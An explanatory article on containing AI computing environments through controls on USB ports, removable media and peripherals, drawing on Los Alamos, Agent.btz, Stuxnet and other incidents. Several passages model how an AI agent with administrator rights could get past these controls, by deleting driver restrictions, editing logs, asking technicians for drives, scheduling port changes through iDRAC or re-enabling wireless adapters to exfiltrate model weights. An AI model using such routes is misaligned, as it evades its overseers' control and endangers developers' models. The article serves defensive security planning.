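# Restricting USB ports, removable media and other peripherals to contain AI computing environments

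## What peripheral restrictions are and whom they are meant to stop

Peripheral restrictions are controls on a computer's ports and the devices people attach to them. An organisation can remove the USB sockets from a server, switch them off in firmware, set the operating system to refuse flash drives, or connect every device through a separate box that filters its traffic. These controls are meant to stop people from bringing unwanted code onto the machine or taking valuable data from it. Military and industrial sites have restricted removable media for these reasons for years. The same reasons apply to AI developers, since a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy. Developers may also need to contain an AI system that runs commands on the machine.

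### Hosts, ports and removable media

The host is the computer, including its operating system, that runs the contained software. A port is where a device attaches to the host, and a bus is the shared connection over which the host and its devices exchange data. A peripheral is any device attached through a port or bus, including keyboards, flash drives, network cards and the accelerators (mostly graphics processors) that train and run AI models.

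Removable media are storage that a person can detach and carry away. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists optical discs, external drives, tapes, and flash memory devices and cards under *removable media*. Its entry for *removable media device* covers only a component with data storage "as its primary function". Storage is not a phone's primary function, but Angel, Wahby and colleagues point out in *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (2015) that a phone may present a camera, a network adapter and a storage device through one plug. A site that bans removable media and applies NIST's device definition literally would therefore still allow phones.

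The Universal Serial Bus (USB) is the hardest port to restrict because it does so many jobs. According to IEEE's *Universal Serial Bus (usb)*, it dates from 1996 and replaced the separate connectors of keyboards, mice, storage, printers and modems. A site could once remove the socket for a disk drive and keep the one for a keyboard, but a USB socket accepts both. USB devices and hubs form a tree with a host controller at its root. The controller starts every transfer and has direct memory access (DMA), meaning it can read and write the host's memory without going through the processor.

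### Three AI computing environments

A researcher's workstation stands within reach of whoever is in the room. It needs a keyboard and a mouse, probably a headset, so some of its ports have to work. It may hold source code and the credentials for larger machines, and a coding agent may run on it with the researcher's own permissions. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands on a host.)

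A server used for testing agents can do without most peripherals, because nobody types at it in normal operation. The agent usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated workspace such as a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, lists escape from a sandbox to the underlying host among the threats to AI data centres. The server's operators have the least reason to trust the software on it, since the test may be meant to find out how the agent behaves.

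An accelerator cluster holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. They can be stolen from the memory packaged with the accelerators, where they sit during training and use, or from the storage systems that hold saved copies. Each server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the machine remotely. A measure that takes a minute per port on a workstation takes much longer on a cluster, because somebody has to repeat and check it on every server.

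### Code coming in and data going out

*SoK*, a survey of USB attacks and defences by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, distinguishes injecting code into a host from removing data. Many controls work in only one direction. A scanning kiosk at the entrance to a building can catch an infected drive on its way in, but it does not stop a clean drive from leaving full of documents. Encryption protects the data on a drive if its owner loses it but, as the survey notes, does not stop an insider who is allowed to unlock the drive.

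AI developers stand to lose more in a single incident from data copied out than from anything brought in, and a model's size does little to prevent copying. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Angel and colleagues measured 3.4 gigabits per second on an ordinary USB 3 connection. At that rate, copying the model takes about forty minutes if the drive can keep up.

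### Who can do what at a port

An outside attacker cannot reach the port and needs someone on site to plug a device in, which is not difficult to arrange. Tian and colleagues cite a 2006 penetration test in which staff plugged 75% of the drives scattered near a workplace into company computers within three days. In an experiment by the US Department of Homeland Security, 60% of the dropped drives were plugged into government computers, as were 90% of those with a government logo. A later study found that people picked up 98% of planted drives and opened files on 45% of them. Attackers can also tamper with equipment before delivery, or break in over the network, which lets them run software on the host but gives them no physical access to it.

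A human insider can attach a drive, copy data onto it and carry it out of the building. Edward Snowden took top-secret data on a USB drive from a National Security Agency base in Hawaii, where, according to Tian and colleagues, restrictions on taking drives out were lax. Insiders can also open computer cases, swap disks and restart machines from their own media. Insiders can also expose data without meaning to. In 2011 an Australian defence aide lost top-secret documents on a USB drive while travelling through Kuwait.

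An agent on the host can use devices that are already attached, though it cannot plug in new ones. If a technician left a drive in the server, the agent may be able to write to it. It may also be able to use an attached webcam, microphone or wireless adapter. With sufficient privileges, it may even be able to make an attached device act as a different kind of device, because many USB devices accept new firmware without checking where it came from.

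The agent can also ask a person to attach a device. Most technicians would not find it odd to get a message saying that the log disk is full and the job needs an external drive. The dropped-drive experiments did not test such requests, so they don't show how often people would comply. Still, people who will plug in a drive they found on the ground seem unlikely to be much warier of a plausible request from a system they work with every day.

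Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as "insiders" alongside employees and contractors. The label is right about access, since an agent starts out inside the perimeter with working credentials, but it is a poor guide to which port restrictions will stop an agent. Glue in an empty USB socket stops an employee with a flash drive but not an agent that can use a network card. Similarly, a guard who searches bags at the exit can stop an agent only if a person is carrying the drive for it.

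### USB enumeration

Enumeration is the exchange in which a newly attached USB device identifies itself to the host and the host picks a driver, the software that operates the device. Under the *Universal Serial Bus Specification Revision 2.0*, when someone plugs in a device, the hub reports the change to the host while the port is still disabled. The host queries the hub to identify the change, waits at least 100 milliseconds for the power to settle, and then enables and resets the port. The device now responds at a default address and may draw no more than 100 milliamps. The host then assigns the device its own address.

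Next the host reads the device's descriptors, which are short data structures in a fixed format. The device descriptor contains a vendor number, which the USB industry body assigns to each manufacturer, and a product number, which the manufacturer chooses. It can also point to text strings that give the manufacturer's name, the product name and a serial number. The sample in Microsoft's *USB device descriptors* comes from a webcam with vendor number 045E (Microsoft), product number 0728 and the name "Microsoft LifeCam VX-5000". Its serial number field is zero, which under the specification means it has no serial number, so no rule based on descriptors could distinguish two of these webcams.

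Descriptors also carry a class code, which identifies the device as a keyboard, a storage device, a camera and so on. The code can apply to the whole device or to each of its interfaces, which are the separate functions behind one plug. Tian and colleagues give the example of a headset with four interfaces: a microphone, two speakers, and a keyboard for the volume buttons. Someone who plugs in this headset also connects a keyboard, probably without knowing it.

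The host then selects one of the device's configurations, and the operating system binds a driver to each interface. Windows builds a hardware ID from the reported vendor and product numbers. Operating systems also include generic drivers for common device classes, so a keyboard from an unknown maker works at once, often without the user's confirmation.

The host verifies nothing during this sequence. Every value it has read came from the device, and devices "self-report their identity and capabilities without authentication", as Angel and colleagues put it. An attacker can reprogram the vendor and product numbers. In an attack called BadUSB, a flash drive with altered firmware presents itself as a keyboard and types commands. *FirmUSB* (2017) stresses that this happens entirely within the USB protocol. A filter that looks for malformed messages would therefore miss the attack.

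In 2014 the USB industry's standards body was still advising consumers to make sure that their devices came from a trusted source. Tian and colleagues object that consumers have no way to establish this. By 2016 the body had introduced an authentication scheme for devices with the newer Type-C connector. Tian and colleagues checked the scheme's design with formal methods (mathematical proof) and found fundamental flaws. Older equipment is a separate obstacle. According to *MAGNETO* (2020), manufacturers would have to redesign both the hardware and the software of the interface to put certificates into regular USB 2.0 and 3.0 devices. A host that has to accept ordinary keyboards therefore cannot require proof of identity.

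### The enforcement point

The enforcement point is whatever applies a restriction. It may be the hardware itself (if a connector has been removed), the firmware, the operating system, a hypervisor (the software layer that runs virtual machines) or an external device. *USBCaptchaIn* (2018), a design for industrial control systems, puts a small box between the USB device and the host. The box records what the device declares during enumeration and chooses which traffic to filter based on whether the device has passed an authorisation procedure.

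The main rule for judging these options is that a restriction binds an actor only if that actor cannot change the component that applies it. Even an actor who cannot change that component may find a way around the restriction.

Angel and colleagues reached a similar view by considering hostile devices. They object to the rules that operating systems such as Linux use to refuse devices, partly because the rules rely on the identity a device reports and partly because a malicious device, such as a fake keyboard, could type the command that switches them off. Their system, Cinch, therefore hands the USB controller to a separate, untrusted virtual machine. Traffic reaches the protected virtual machine only through a gateway, which runs outside both virtual machines and checks the traffic against a policy. Cinch adds less than 3 milliseconds of delay and cuts the top USB 3 speed by 38%.

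This arrangement works well against a malicious flash drive, but it is less clear that it works as well against an agent. Angel and colleagues assume that the protected machine's operating system may be buggy but is not malicious, and an agent that controls the machine breaks that assumption. The gateway's position should help, because the agent would have to break out of its virtual machine to alter the policy. But the designers built and tested Cinch against attacks from peripherals, not from the machine it protects.

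Suppose an administrator has set a server's operating system never to load the driver for USB storage, and a technician has left a flash drive plugged in. The server still enumerates the drive, assigning it an address, reading its descriptors and identifying it as a storage device. But the operating system doesn't load the driver, so the drive never appears as a disk.

An agent running on the server under an ordinary user account can see that a USB device is present, but it has no permission to edit the setting or load a driver, so the restriction binds it. This holds only as long as the operating system enforces the limits on ordinary users. Tian and colleagues cite an exploit that let any user of a Linux system bypass its restrictions and reach every USB device attached to it. The restriction would not stop an agent that could find and use such a flaw.

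If the agent instead has administrator rights, perhaps because its task involves installing software, it can delete the setting, load the driver, mount the drive and copy files to it. This takes the same few commands that a human administrator would use, and nobody has to touch the hardware. The agent can also edit local logs, so they are unreliable evidence of what it did. The setting restricts this agent only as long as the agent leaves it in place.

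The same setting affects the other two actors differently. An outsider whose infected drive ends up in the server cannot change the configuration, so the server cannot read the files on the drive. But the setting covers only storage, so it does not stop a drive that presents itself as a keyboard. It blocks an insider with an ordinary account until he restarts the machine from his own disk, if the firmware permits that, and it does not block an insider who has the administrator's password.

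To restrict a privileged agent, the organisation has to take away its administrator rights or enforce the restriction somewhere those rights do not reach. It can remove the drive and the socket. It can run the agent in a virtual machine that has no USB controller, since even full administrator rights inside the virtual machine do not let the agent change the hypervisor's settings. Or it can disable the ports in firmware, below the operating system. On servers, the BMC can change firmware settings, so this works only while the agent has no route to the BMC.

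## How military, nuclear and industrial sites came to restrict removable media

Organisations have usually restricted removable media after an incident, such as a missing disk or a worm infection. The site then banned, counted or locked up the type of media involved. One of the longest public records of this comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. Like an AI developer, the laboratory had to let many people compute with valuable data that would fit on pocket-sized media.

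### Los Alamos and the move to diskless workstations

In 1999 investigators accused a Los Alamos scientist of copying nuclear secrets from classified computers onto unmarked disks and taking the disks out of the secure area. He later pleaded guilty to mishandling classified information. The Energy Secretary ordered the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data onto unclassified systems or devices. The order specifically covered ports that people could use to download files, according to the Energy Department inspector general's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007). But the department never wrote that requirement into its cyber security policy, and Los Alamos only partly carried it out.

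The next year two hard drives disappeared from a vault. Each was the size of a deck of cards, held nuclear weapon design information, and fitted the laptops of an emergency team that disables nuclear devices. Two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton, reviewed the case for the President in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). Staff noticed on 7 May that the drives were missing and should have reported it within eight hours, but senior managers did not find out until 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the division's security perimeter. Baker and Hamilton could not establish where the drives had been or whether anyone had copied them.

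The documents on the drives were classified only as Secret. Baker and Hamilton did not dispute the classification, but they argued that collecting so many documents on one small device created a greater risk than any single document did. They said such collections needed stronger protection, and recommended encrypting the drives, putting bar codes on them and recording who took them out. They also suggested that the emergency team use secure communications in the field so that it would not have to carry drives.

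Baker and Hamilton also worried about the burden of security rules. Some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. The two also wanted to end the department's "zero tolerance" policy because fear of punishment discouraged people from reporting mistakes.

According to the *Letter from POGO to DOE Secretary Bodman regarding unnecessary ongoing cybersecurity weaknesses*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, officials met in August 2000 to discuss eliminating removable media from the whole nuclear weapons complex. The plan would have taken less than six months and cost $10 million to $15 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, blocked the plan.

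The idea came back in May 2004, when Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed diskless workstations for classified work within five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004). A diskless workstation has no drive and gets its files over the network from a server in a guarded room, so the user has no disk to remove. Los Alamos was also reducing its stock of recordable media. *Media missing at Los Alamos*, a press report from that month, put the cut at 50,000 items, or 60%, since December, which implies that about 33,000 remained.

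On 7 July 2004 an inventory failed to find two zip discs, a kind of high-capacity floppy disk. The laboratory suspended all operations and began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults. Later that month Energy Secretary Abraham halted work with classified removable media at every U.S. Department of Energy site. The department's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) set out the terms. Each site had to count every item and repeat the count weekly. Trained custodians would keep the media in approved repositories and formally check items out, and an independent team had to verify this before work resumed. The Deputy Secretary of Energy had to personally approve any exception.

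CBS News reported that the two missing discs had never existed and that someone had recorded bar codes for them anyway. Baker and Hamilton had recommended bar codes among other measures, but the laboratory's records were wrong, so it could not tell a stolen disc from a clerical error. NNSA penalised the University of California by cutting its fee for managing the laboratory to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million (NNSA, 2005). The shutdown lasted up to ten months and cost as much as $370 million, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The plan from 2000 would have cost much less than the shutdown, even if it had gone several times over budget.

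The weekly counts did not prevent the next loss. In October 2006 police searching the home of a former subcontractor employee found a flash drive containing images of classified documents, along with more than 200 classified documents on paper. The material came from a project to scan and archive laboratory files. (The Project On Government Oversight gave a different count, of three memory sticks holding 408 documents.)

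Friedman's inspectors found many USB and FireWire ports still open seven years after the order to control them. FireWire was another connector for external drives. In emails from March and April 2006, laboratory officials had recognised that anyone could copy classified files to a plug-in recording device, but they never fixed the problem across the laboratory. In 2000, by contrast, the laboratory's director had said new restrictions on downloading made it impossible to copy the missing drives on site, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000).

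Los Alamos had bought locks for its computer racks after an earlier scare in 2002. Managers then decided that a rack in a vault needed no lock if its computers contained no removable media. This addressed the risk of someone pulling a disk out of a machine, but anyone who could reach an open USB port could still copy the machine's data onto a new removable device. A manager conceded to the inspectors that using the locks would have blocked access to the ports and could have prevented the download.

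Nobody was checking that the controls described in the security plans existed. The federal officials who approved the plans had 1.5 staff years for the task and did not inspect the computers. Another office normally inspected every two years, but about four years had passed since its last visit, partly because of the 2004 shutdown over two discs that had never existed. An earlier inspection might have found the open ports.

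This time the department acted on the ports themselves. The Project On Government Oversight wrote that NNSA began filling them with glue as a stopgap. The move to diskless workstations finally got a deadline of 30 September 2008. In March of that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008) reported that the work was on schedule. Classified offices would lose the ability to write to portable media, and all writable media would stay in rooms with controlled access. When some groups asked for exemptions, the laboratory considered whether it could remove their workstations or relocate their staff, and whether any needed a permanent exemption.

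GAO counted more than 4,300 pieces of classified removable media still in use in 2008, far fewer than the 2004 figures imply. The next year its auditors found short-term gains but could not tell whether Los Alamos would sustain them, according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009). Each division was still securing its own computers in its own way.

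### The 2008 worm and the Pentagon's ban

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code on the drive copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the region, and spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, made the details public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010).

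The worm, known as Agent.btz, exploited a Windows convenience feature called autorun. It copied itself onto every drive attached to an infected computer and added a small instruction file to each drive's top folder. When someone plugged one of those drives into another computer, Windows read the file and started the worm without the user opening anything. The worm could then search that computer for data and connect to a remote server.

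Until then the Pentagon had not thought that anyone could penetrate its classified networks, Lynn said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Live Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*. Because the classified and unclassified networks were separate, someone had used a thumb drive to move data to the classified side, and the drive carried the worm across.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. SecurityWeek reported that some commentators found his account hard to believe, and the worm was relatively unsophisticated. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn replied, according to Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). Lynn wrote that the program was poised to send operational plans to an adversary, but he did not claim that it had sent any.

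The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. By one widely repeated figure, 300,000 computers were infected, which would be about 4% of the seven million computing devices that Lynn says the military had. The Pentagon turned off autorun and, in November 2008, banned flash drives and other removable media. It also combined its scattered cyber defence units into a single Cyber Command.

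The ban lasted about 15 months. In February 2010 the Pentagon allowed flash drives again, but only if the government owned the drive and no suitable network connection was available. Units in the field often had slow connections or none, so a drive was the practical way for them to move a large file.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, crossed a similar boundary to destroy machinery. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. The worm infected companies and computers outside the plant, spreading through USB drives and other routes, until somebody carried it inside.

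Turning off autorun did not help against Stuxnet, which exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed the icons of shortcut files. A user could run the worm just by viewing the contents of an infected drive. Stuxnet then searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges they drove while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts have estimated that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

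Nobody needed to direct the worm while it did this. Its creators had built the choice of target and the method of sabotage into the code, because they could not count on being able to send it commands once it was inside the plant.

Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw in August 2010, but the patch was incomplete, and the company issued another in 2015. A plant that kept its Windows machines fully updated would still have been exposed to a variant of the same attack for more than four years.

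### Manning's rewritable discs

Early in 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, took hundreds of thousands of military reports from the network for Secret information. She did this without malware, by copying the files to a rewritable disc of the kind people brought to work for music and carrying it out of the building. WikiLeaks later published the reports along with a large collection of diplomatic cables.

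Manning had authorised access to the files, so reading them did not register on the network as an intrusion. The computer she used also had a working disc writer, more than a year after the Pentagon banned removable media.

In December 2010 the military ordered personnel to stop using removable media on the Secret network and threatened offenders with court-martial. It then disabled writing to removable media on most of the network's computers, but still allowed it under supervision on machines whose users had to move files for their work. These measures made it harder for an ordinary analyst to copy files. They did not stop Edward Snowden in 2013. He was a system administrator, and administrators are often exempt from such rules.

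### The dropped-drive experiment

Agent.btz and Stuxnet both relied on people plugging in infected drives. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested how readily people plug in a drive they know nothing about in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016). In April 2015 they dropped 297 flash drives around the campus of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Some had keys attached or a return address, others were labeled "confidential" or "final exam solutions", and the rest had no label.

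The files on the drives looked like documents, exams or holiday photos but were web pages. When someone opened one on a computer with an internet connection, the page requested an image from the researchers' server, which recorded that the file was opened. The page ran no code on the computer. It explained the study and invited the person to take a survey.

People opened files on 135 drives, or 45%. The first connection came less than six minutes after the researchers dropped the drive, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. By the end of the experiment, 290 drives, or 98%, were gone from where they had been dropped. Tischer and colleagues put the success rate between 45% and 98%, because someone could have plugged in a drive without opening a file.

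The upper figure overstates the attacker's success. People returned 54 drives to the researchers, who report that 36 of these had never been in a computer, so at most 254 drives, or 86%, were plugged in. The lower figure applies to malware that runs when someone opens a file, but an attack that starts on connection, such as one using a flash drive that identifies itself as a keyboard, could succeed more often.

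Tempting labels made no measurable difference. People opened files on half of the drives marked "confidential" and on 45% of the unlabelled ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They opened files on only 29% of the drives with a return address, perhaps because they could contact the owner without looking at the files. Of the 62 people who answered the survey, 68% said they wanted to return the drive and 18% said they were curious. But on the personal-looking drives, nearly half of the finders whose first opened file the researchers tabulated started with the holiday photos, although the drives also held a résumé with the owner's name.

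About two-thirds of the respondents took no precautions. Five deliberately used a computer they were willing to sacrifice. One said theirs belonged to the university, a choice that protected the finder's own laptop but put the university's network at risk. By the third day, students had discussed the drives on Facebook and Reddit, and someone claiming to work in IT had told people to leave them alone, but people continued to plug them in.

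A university is an easier target than a secure laboratory, and most of the respondents were students. Other tests have found very different rates, as low as 17% in a study of public places in four cities. An AI developer should not expect 45% of its engineers to plug in a drive they find. But even if only one in fifty did, an attacker who scattered a hundred drives would probably succeed, so staff training is not a substitute for configuring hosts to block unknown devices.

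### IBM's ban on removable storage

In May 2018, IBM's security chief told employees that the company would stop them from copying data to any removable storage device, including flash drives and memory cards. Some parts of IBM already had this rule, and the company was now extending it worldwide. IBM feared financial and reputational damage from lost or misused devices, and it acknowledged that the change would disrupt some people's work.

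Unlike the government bans, IBM's ban did not follow a single publicly known disaster. Employees still needed to move data, and IBM told them to use its internal file-sharing service, which could record who had taken what. A flash drive could not keep such a record. But anyone who took over an employee's account could now move data through the service without touching a device.

### What carries over to AI agents

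These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often restrictions work, because successful restrictions leave little evidence and some failures are never discovered. Friedman told Congress that nobody might ever have learned of the Los Alamos theft if police had not discovered it by chance in 2006. The cases do show how restrictions fail, and some of those failures would matter just as much if an AI agent were running on the host.

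These sites tended to restrict whatever device had caused the last incident. Los Alamos counted its disks and then lost data through open ports. The Pentagon turned off autorun, but Stuxnet's creators found another way to run code from a drive. An AI agent would make this problem worse because it can try each attached device in turn, without waiting for a person to notice which one was left unrestricted.

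Exceptions to a ban on removable media create another risk. The Pentagon brought flash drives back because people needed them, and an AI cluster will also need software updates, new datasets and replacement disks. When a technician attaches an approved drive, the approval covers the person and the device, but not what the AI agent might write to the drive while it is connected. The technician could then carry the agent's files out of the building in good faith, just as somebody carried Stuxnet into Natanz.

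Stuxnet is the closest precedent here for software that acts on its own, but the worm could do only what its creators had planned. If its routes had failed, it could not have invented a new one or talked a technician into helping, as a capable agent might. However, skilled attackers had prepared Stuxnet for this target, whereas an agent that starts misbehaving during a test may know very little about the site around it.

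Some of the historical remedies depend on people having something to lose. The threat of a court-martial might have deterred another analyst from copying files, but there is no reason to expect it to deter an AI agent. Weekly inventories can reveal that a disk is missing, but they can't detect that an agent has sent a copy of a model over the network.

Diskless workstations make it harder for both employees and AI agents to take data, though they are less effective against agents. An employee has no disk to remove, and if the ports are also closed, neither an employee nor an agent can save a copy locally. But the design keeps all the data on central servers, which the workstation must reach over a network. An agent with permission to read model weights on those servers doesn't need a local disk, and if it can also reach an outside network, the restriction does little to stop it from sending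 the weights out.

The lesson that applies most directly to AI agents is Friedman's recommendation to separate the jobs of system administrator and security officer. At Los Alamos one person often held both jobs, and could grant access to a classified computer and then approve that decision. An agent with administrator rights can also be able to approve its own decisions, so the developer needs to keep device approvals and logs on a separate system, under accounts that the agent cannot use.

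## Removing, blocking and disabling ports in hardware and firmware

Putting glue into USB ports, as NNSA did, is one of several ways to disable them. An organisation can also buy computers without the port, remove the parts behind it, lock the case, or switch the port off in firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware before the operating system loads. Software can't reverse the physical measures, but those measures make a machine harder to repair.

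### Physical and logical disabling under SC-41

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's main catalogue of security requirements, includes a control, SC-41, that requires organisations adopting it to disable or remove ports and input/output devices. The aim is to keep data from leaving and malicious code from entering. NIST's examples are USB, Thunderbolt and FireWire ports and disc drives. The organisation decides which ports to disable or remove, on which systems, and whether to do so physically, such as by pulling out a DVD drive, or logically, such as by turning the drive off in the firmware settings.

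The previous revision, which STIG Viewer's *SC-41 PORT AND I/O DEVICE ACCESS* reproduces, allowed only physical disabling or removal. The current text also allows logical disabling but calls the physical option "the stronger action". NIST doesn't explain why, but the main reason is probably that only someone at the machine can reverse it. Replacing a missing connector also takes a tool and a spare part, whereas anyone with the right password, or software that has obtained it, can undo a setting, perhaps from another building.

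Settings can also change by accident. Dell's servers ship with all USB ports enabled, so restoring the default settings would re-enable them. An inspector can see that a connector is missing, but usually has to rely on the machine's own output to check a setting.

Most organisations don't have to adopt SC-41. STIG Viewer lists the older version with priority P0, the code NIST gave to controls that none of its standard baselines required. The US Defense Department includes SC-41 in Impact Level 6, its rules for cloud systems that hold Secret information. But according to myctrl.tools' *SC-41 Port and I/O Device Access*, that level does not specify which ports or systems the control covers, so one site could satisfy it by removing every USB port and another by disabling a single disc drive.

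### Leaving parts out or removing them

The strongest measure is to order the machine without the port, since no setting can then bring it back.

Buyers who want servers without USB ports depend on what manufacturers sell. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, an eight-accelerator rack server for training large models, has three full-size USB ports and a micro-USB port for management. Dell (2025) describes only the micro-USB port as optional. A buyer who wanted none of these ports would probably need a custom build, which may be realistic for an order of thousands of servers but not for a few.

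Removing a port after delivery takes more work. The XE9680's front USB port is part of its right control panel. Under Dell's instructions, a technician replacing this panel must first take out ten other parts, including the power supplies, fan cage and drive cage. The panel also holds the power button, so the site would have to keep the panel and cut off or disconnect the USB port. This might void the warranty, and if the panel later failed, the replacement would arrive with a working port.

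An insider with enough time can still restore USB by installing an ordinary add-in card with USB ports in one of the XE9680's ten expansion slots. The site could detect the card by comparing the server's hardware with the original order. An AI agent can't install a card, so removing ports is more reliable against an agent than against an insider.

### Blocking sockets and locking the case

A locking plug for a USB socket is cheap, and anyone with the key can remove it for a repair. Glue is cheaper but ruins the socket. Either will stop a person who acts on impulse or has only a moment alone with the machine. Someone with pliers and a few minutes can probably force out a plastic plug, though the damage should be visible at the next inspection.

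Plugs and glue cover only the sockets on the outside of a server, and an AI developer who inspects only the outside would miss the connectors inside. Dell's R760xa, another server for accelerators, has a USB connector on its main circuit board, inside the case, according to Dell's service manual. Boards can also have debugging connectors such as JTAG, which engineers use to read and control chips directly. The Aerospace Corporation includes JTAG among the ports that spacecraft builders should be able to disable under SC-41.

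Locking the case protects both these internal connectors and the firmware settings. Dell's boards have jumpers, pairs of pins that a technician can bridge with a small cap. One jumper disables and clears the firmware passwords, as Dell explains in a server manual. Another erases the settings at the next start, according to the copy of a Dell manual on ManualsOnline. Someone who can open the case can therefore undo an administrator's settings without the password.

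The XE9680 has an intrusion switch that detects when someone opens the case. A numbered seal across the cover does a similar job without electronics. Both depend on someone checking them, and every repair breaks the seal. A cluster with thousands of servers will need constant repairs, so staff have to record each new seal number to be able to tell a repair from a break-in.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable state attackers, goes further by calling for accelerators that hold model weights to detect tampering and perhaps erase sensitive data in response. It also calls for inspections of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections could reveal a part that someone added before delivery, which a seal applied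 on arrival would not.

### Switching ports off in firmware

The firmware of a modern computer is usually called UEFI, or BIOS after the older kind it replaced. On a Dell server, an administrator presses F2 during start-up and opens the integrated devices menu, where the options for the USB ports include "Only Back Ports On" and "All Ports Off". Dell recommends disabling unused USB and serial ports for security. Administrators can do this remotely for a whole cluster through iDRAC, Dell's name for its BMC.

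Disabling ports through iDRAC is as easy to reverse as to apply. An intruder who takes over an iDRAC administrator's account can reopen the ports on every server that the account controls.

"All Ports Off" also leaves some ports working at times. A USB keyboard and mouse still work while the server starts, though not afterwards, according to Quest's *Viewing Integrated Devices*. Someone standing at the machine can open the firmware menu during that time unless it has a password. The micro-USB management port also works whenever the server is off, according to Dell's support article *PowerEdge*. An insider could shut the server down and connect a laptop to iDRAC, but would still have to log in. A separate setting disables this port completely.

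Privileged software may also be able to change the settings. Dell's AI servers support a command-line tool called RACADM, according to a Dell specification sheet. Administrators use it to change firmware settings. An agent with administrator rights on the host may be able to run it there and do the same, unless the organisation has blocked local changes.

A change to the USB port settings takes effect only after a restart, and people would notice a restart that interrupted a training run. But iDRAC can hold the change until the next restart, so an agent with access to iDRAC might wait until shortly before planned maintenance to request that a port be enabled. Even then, the agent could use the port only if someone had left a device in it or later plugged one in.

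Dell also sells a lockdown feature that freezes the configuration, but it requires one of the higher iDRAC licences, and an iDRAC administrator can turn it off. After every restart, the organisation can detect changes by comparing each server's settings with an approved copy on a separate system.

### Starting from external media

An insider can bypass the operating system's rules by restarting the machine from their own drive. To prevent this, an administrator sets the firmware to start only from the internal disk and protects the setting with a password. Secure Boot is not enough on its own because it blocks only unsigned software, and many computers will start a standard signed Linux installer.

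The method varies even within one manufacturer's range. Juniper's *USB Boot and Storage Security* gives instructions for six router models. On two of them, setting an administrator password hides USB drives from the start-up menu. On the other four, the administrator switches off the firmware's USB storage driver.

Juniper then gives a separate procedure for the operating system, because Linux has its own storage driver. If a site follows only the firmware instructions, people can't start the router from a flash drive, but they can still copy files to one. Juniper's sample menu also has two entries for starting over the network, which would remain after USB drives were hidden. An attacker who controlled another machine on the network might still be able to supply an operating system that way.

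Dell puts the boot order, passwords and USB port settings in the same firmware menu, which is convenient for administrators but lets anyone who gets into the menu change all three.

### Wireless parts, cameras and microphones

Removing a built-in camera, microphone or wireless adapter restricts an agent as well as people, because the agent might have used the device without anyone's help.

NIST covers cameras and microphones in SC-15, its control on "collaborative computing devices", which also include networked whiteboards and meeting systems. The basic control prohibits switching these devices on remotely, except where the organisation allows it, and requires a signal, such as a warning light, to people nearby when a device is in use. The signal does little good in an unattended server room.

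An optional addition, SC-15(3), requires the organisation to disable or remove the devices on chosen systems in chosen secure areas. NIST includes it because someone could use the devices to eavesdrop on conversations.

Thiergart and colleagues apply SC-15(3) to all systems and devices in Red Zones, their term for the areas where computers may store or process protected models and secrets. They prohibit cameras, microphones and video conferencing there. They also prohibit wireless devices, which aren't in NIST's text of SC-15(3). They require all equipment to use cables, with wireless capabilities "physically removed or disabled".

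The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but this rule would still help against an agent. Keeping a workstation off outside networks does little good if the agent can use the machine's Wi-Fi adapter to connect to a phone in the corridor. Red Zones also have radio shielding, which should weaken such a signal.

Disabling the adapter with a software switch would be a mistake on any machine where an agent has administrator rights, since the agent could turn it back on. The phrase "physically removed or disabled" could be read to allow this. In many desktop computers the adapter is a small card that a technician can take out in minutes. Some manufacturers solder it to the board instead, and then buying a different model is easier than removing the adapter.

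Staff in a Red Zone have to leave the area to join a video call. They also have to leave their phones outside, because phones have their own cameras, microphones and radios. SC-15(3) covers phones only if the organisation counts them among its systems, but another NIST control, SC-42, allows it to ban them from chosen areas.

### Keyboards and service staff

An insider can unplug a workstation's keyboard and attach a drive to the same port, so blocking the other ports gains little unless this one is also protected. A lock can hold the keyboard's plug in place. Some computers still have the older round PS/2 connector, which works with keyboards and mice but not with drives.

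Another option is an external filter, like the USBCaptchaIn box. *IO Port Restriction*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of defences, describes a filter that checks each attached device's type against an allowlist of permitted types. An ordinary flash drive would fail this check, but a BadUSB drive that identifies itself as a keyboard would probably pass.

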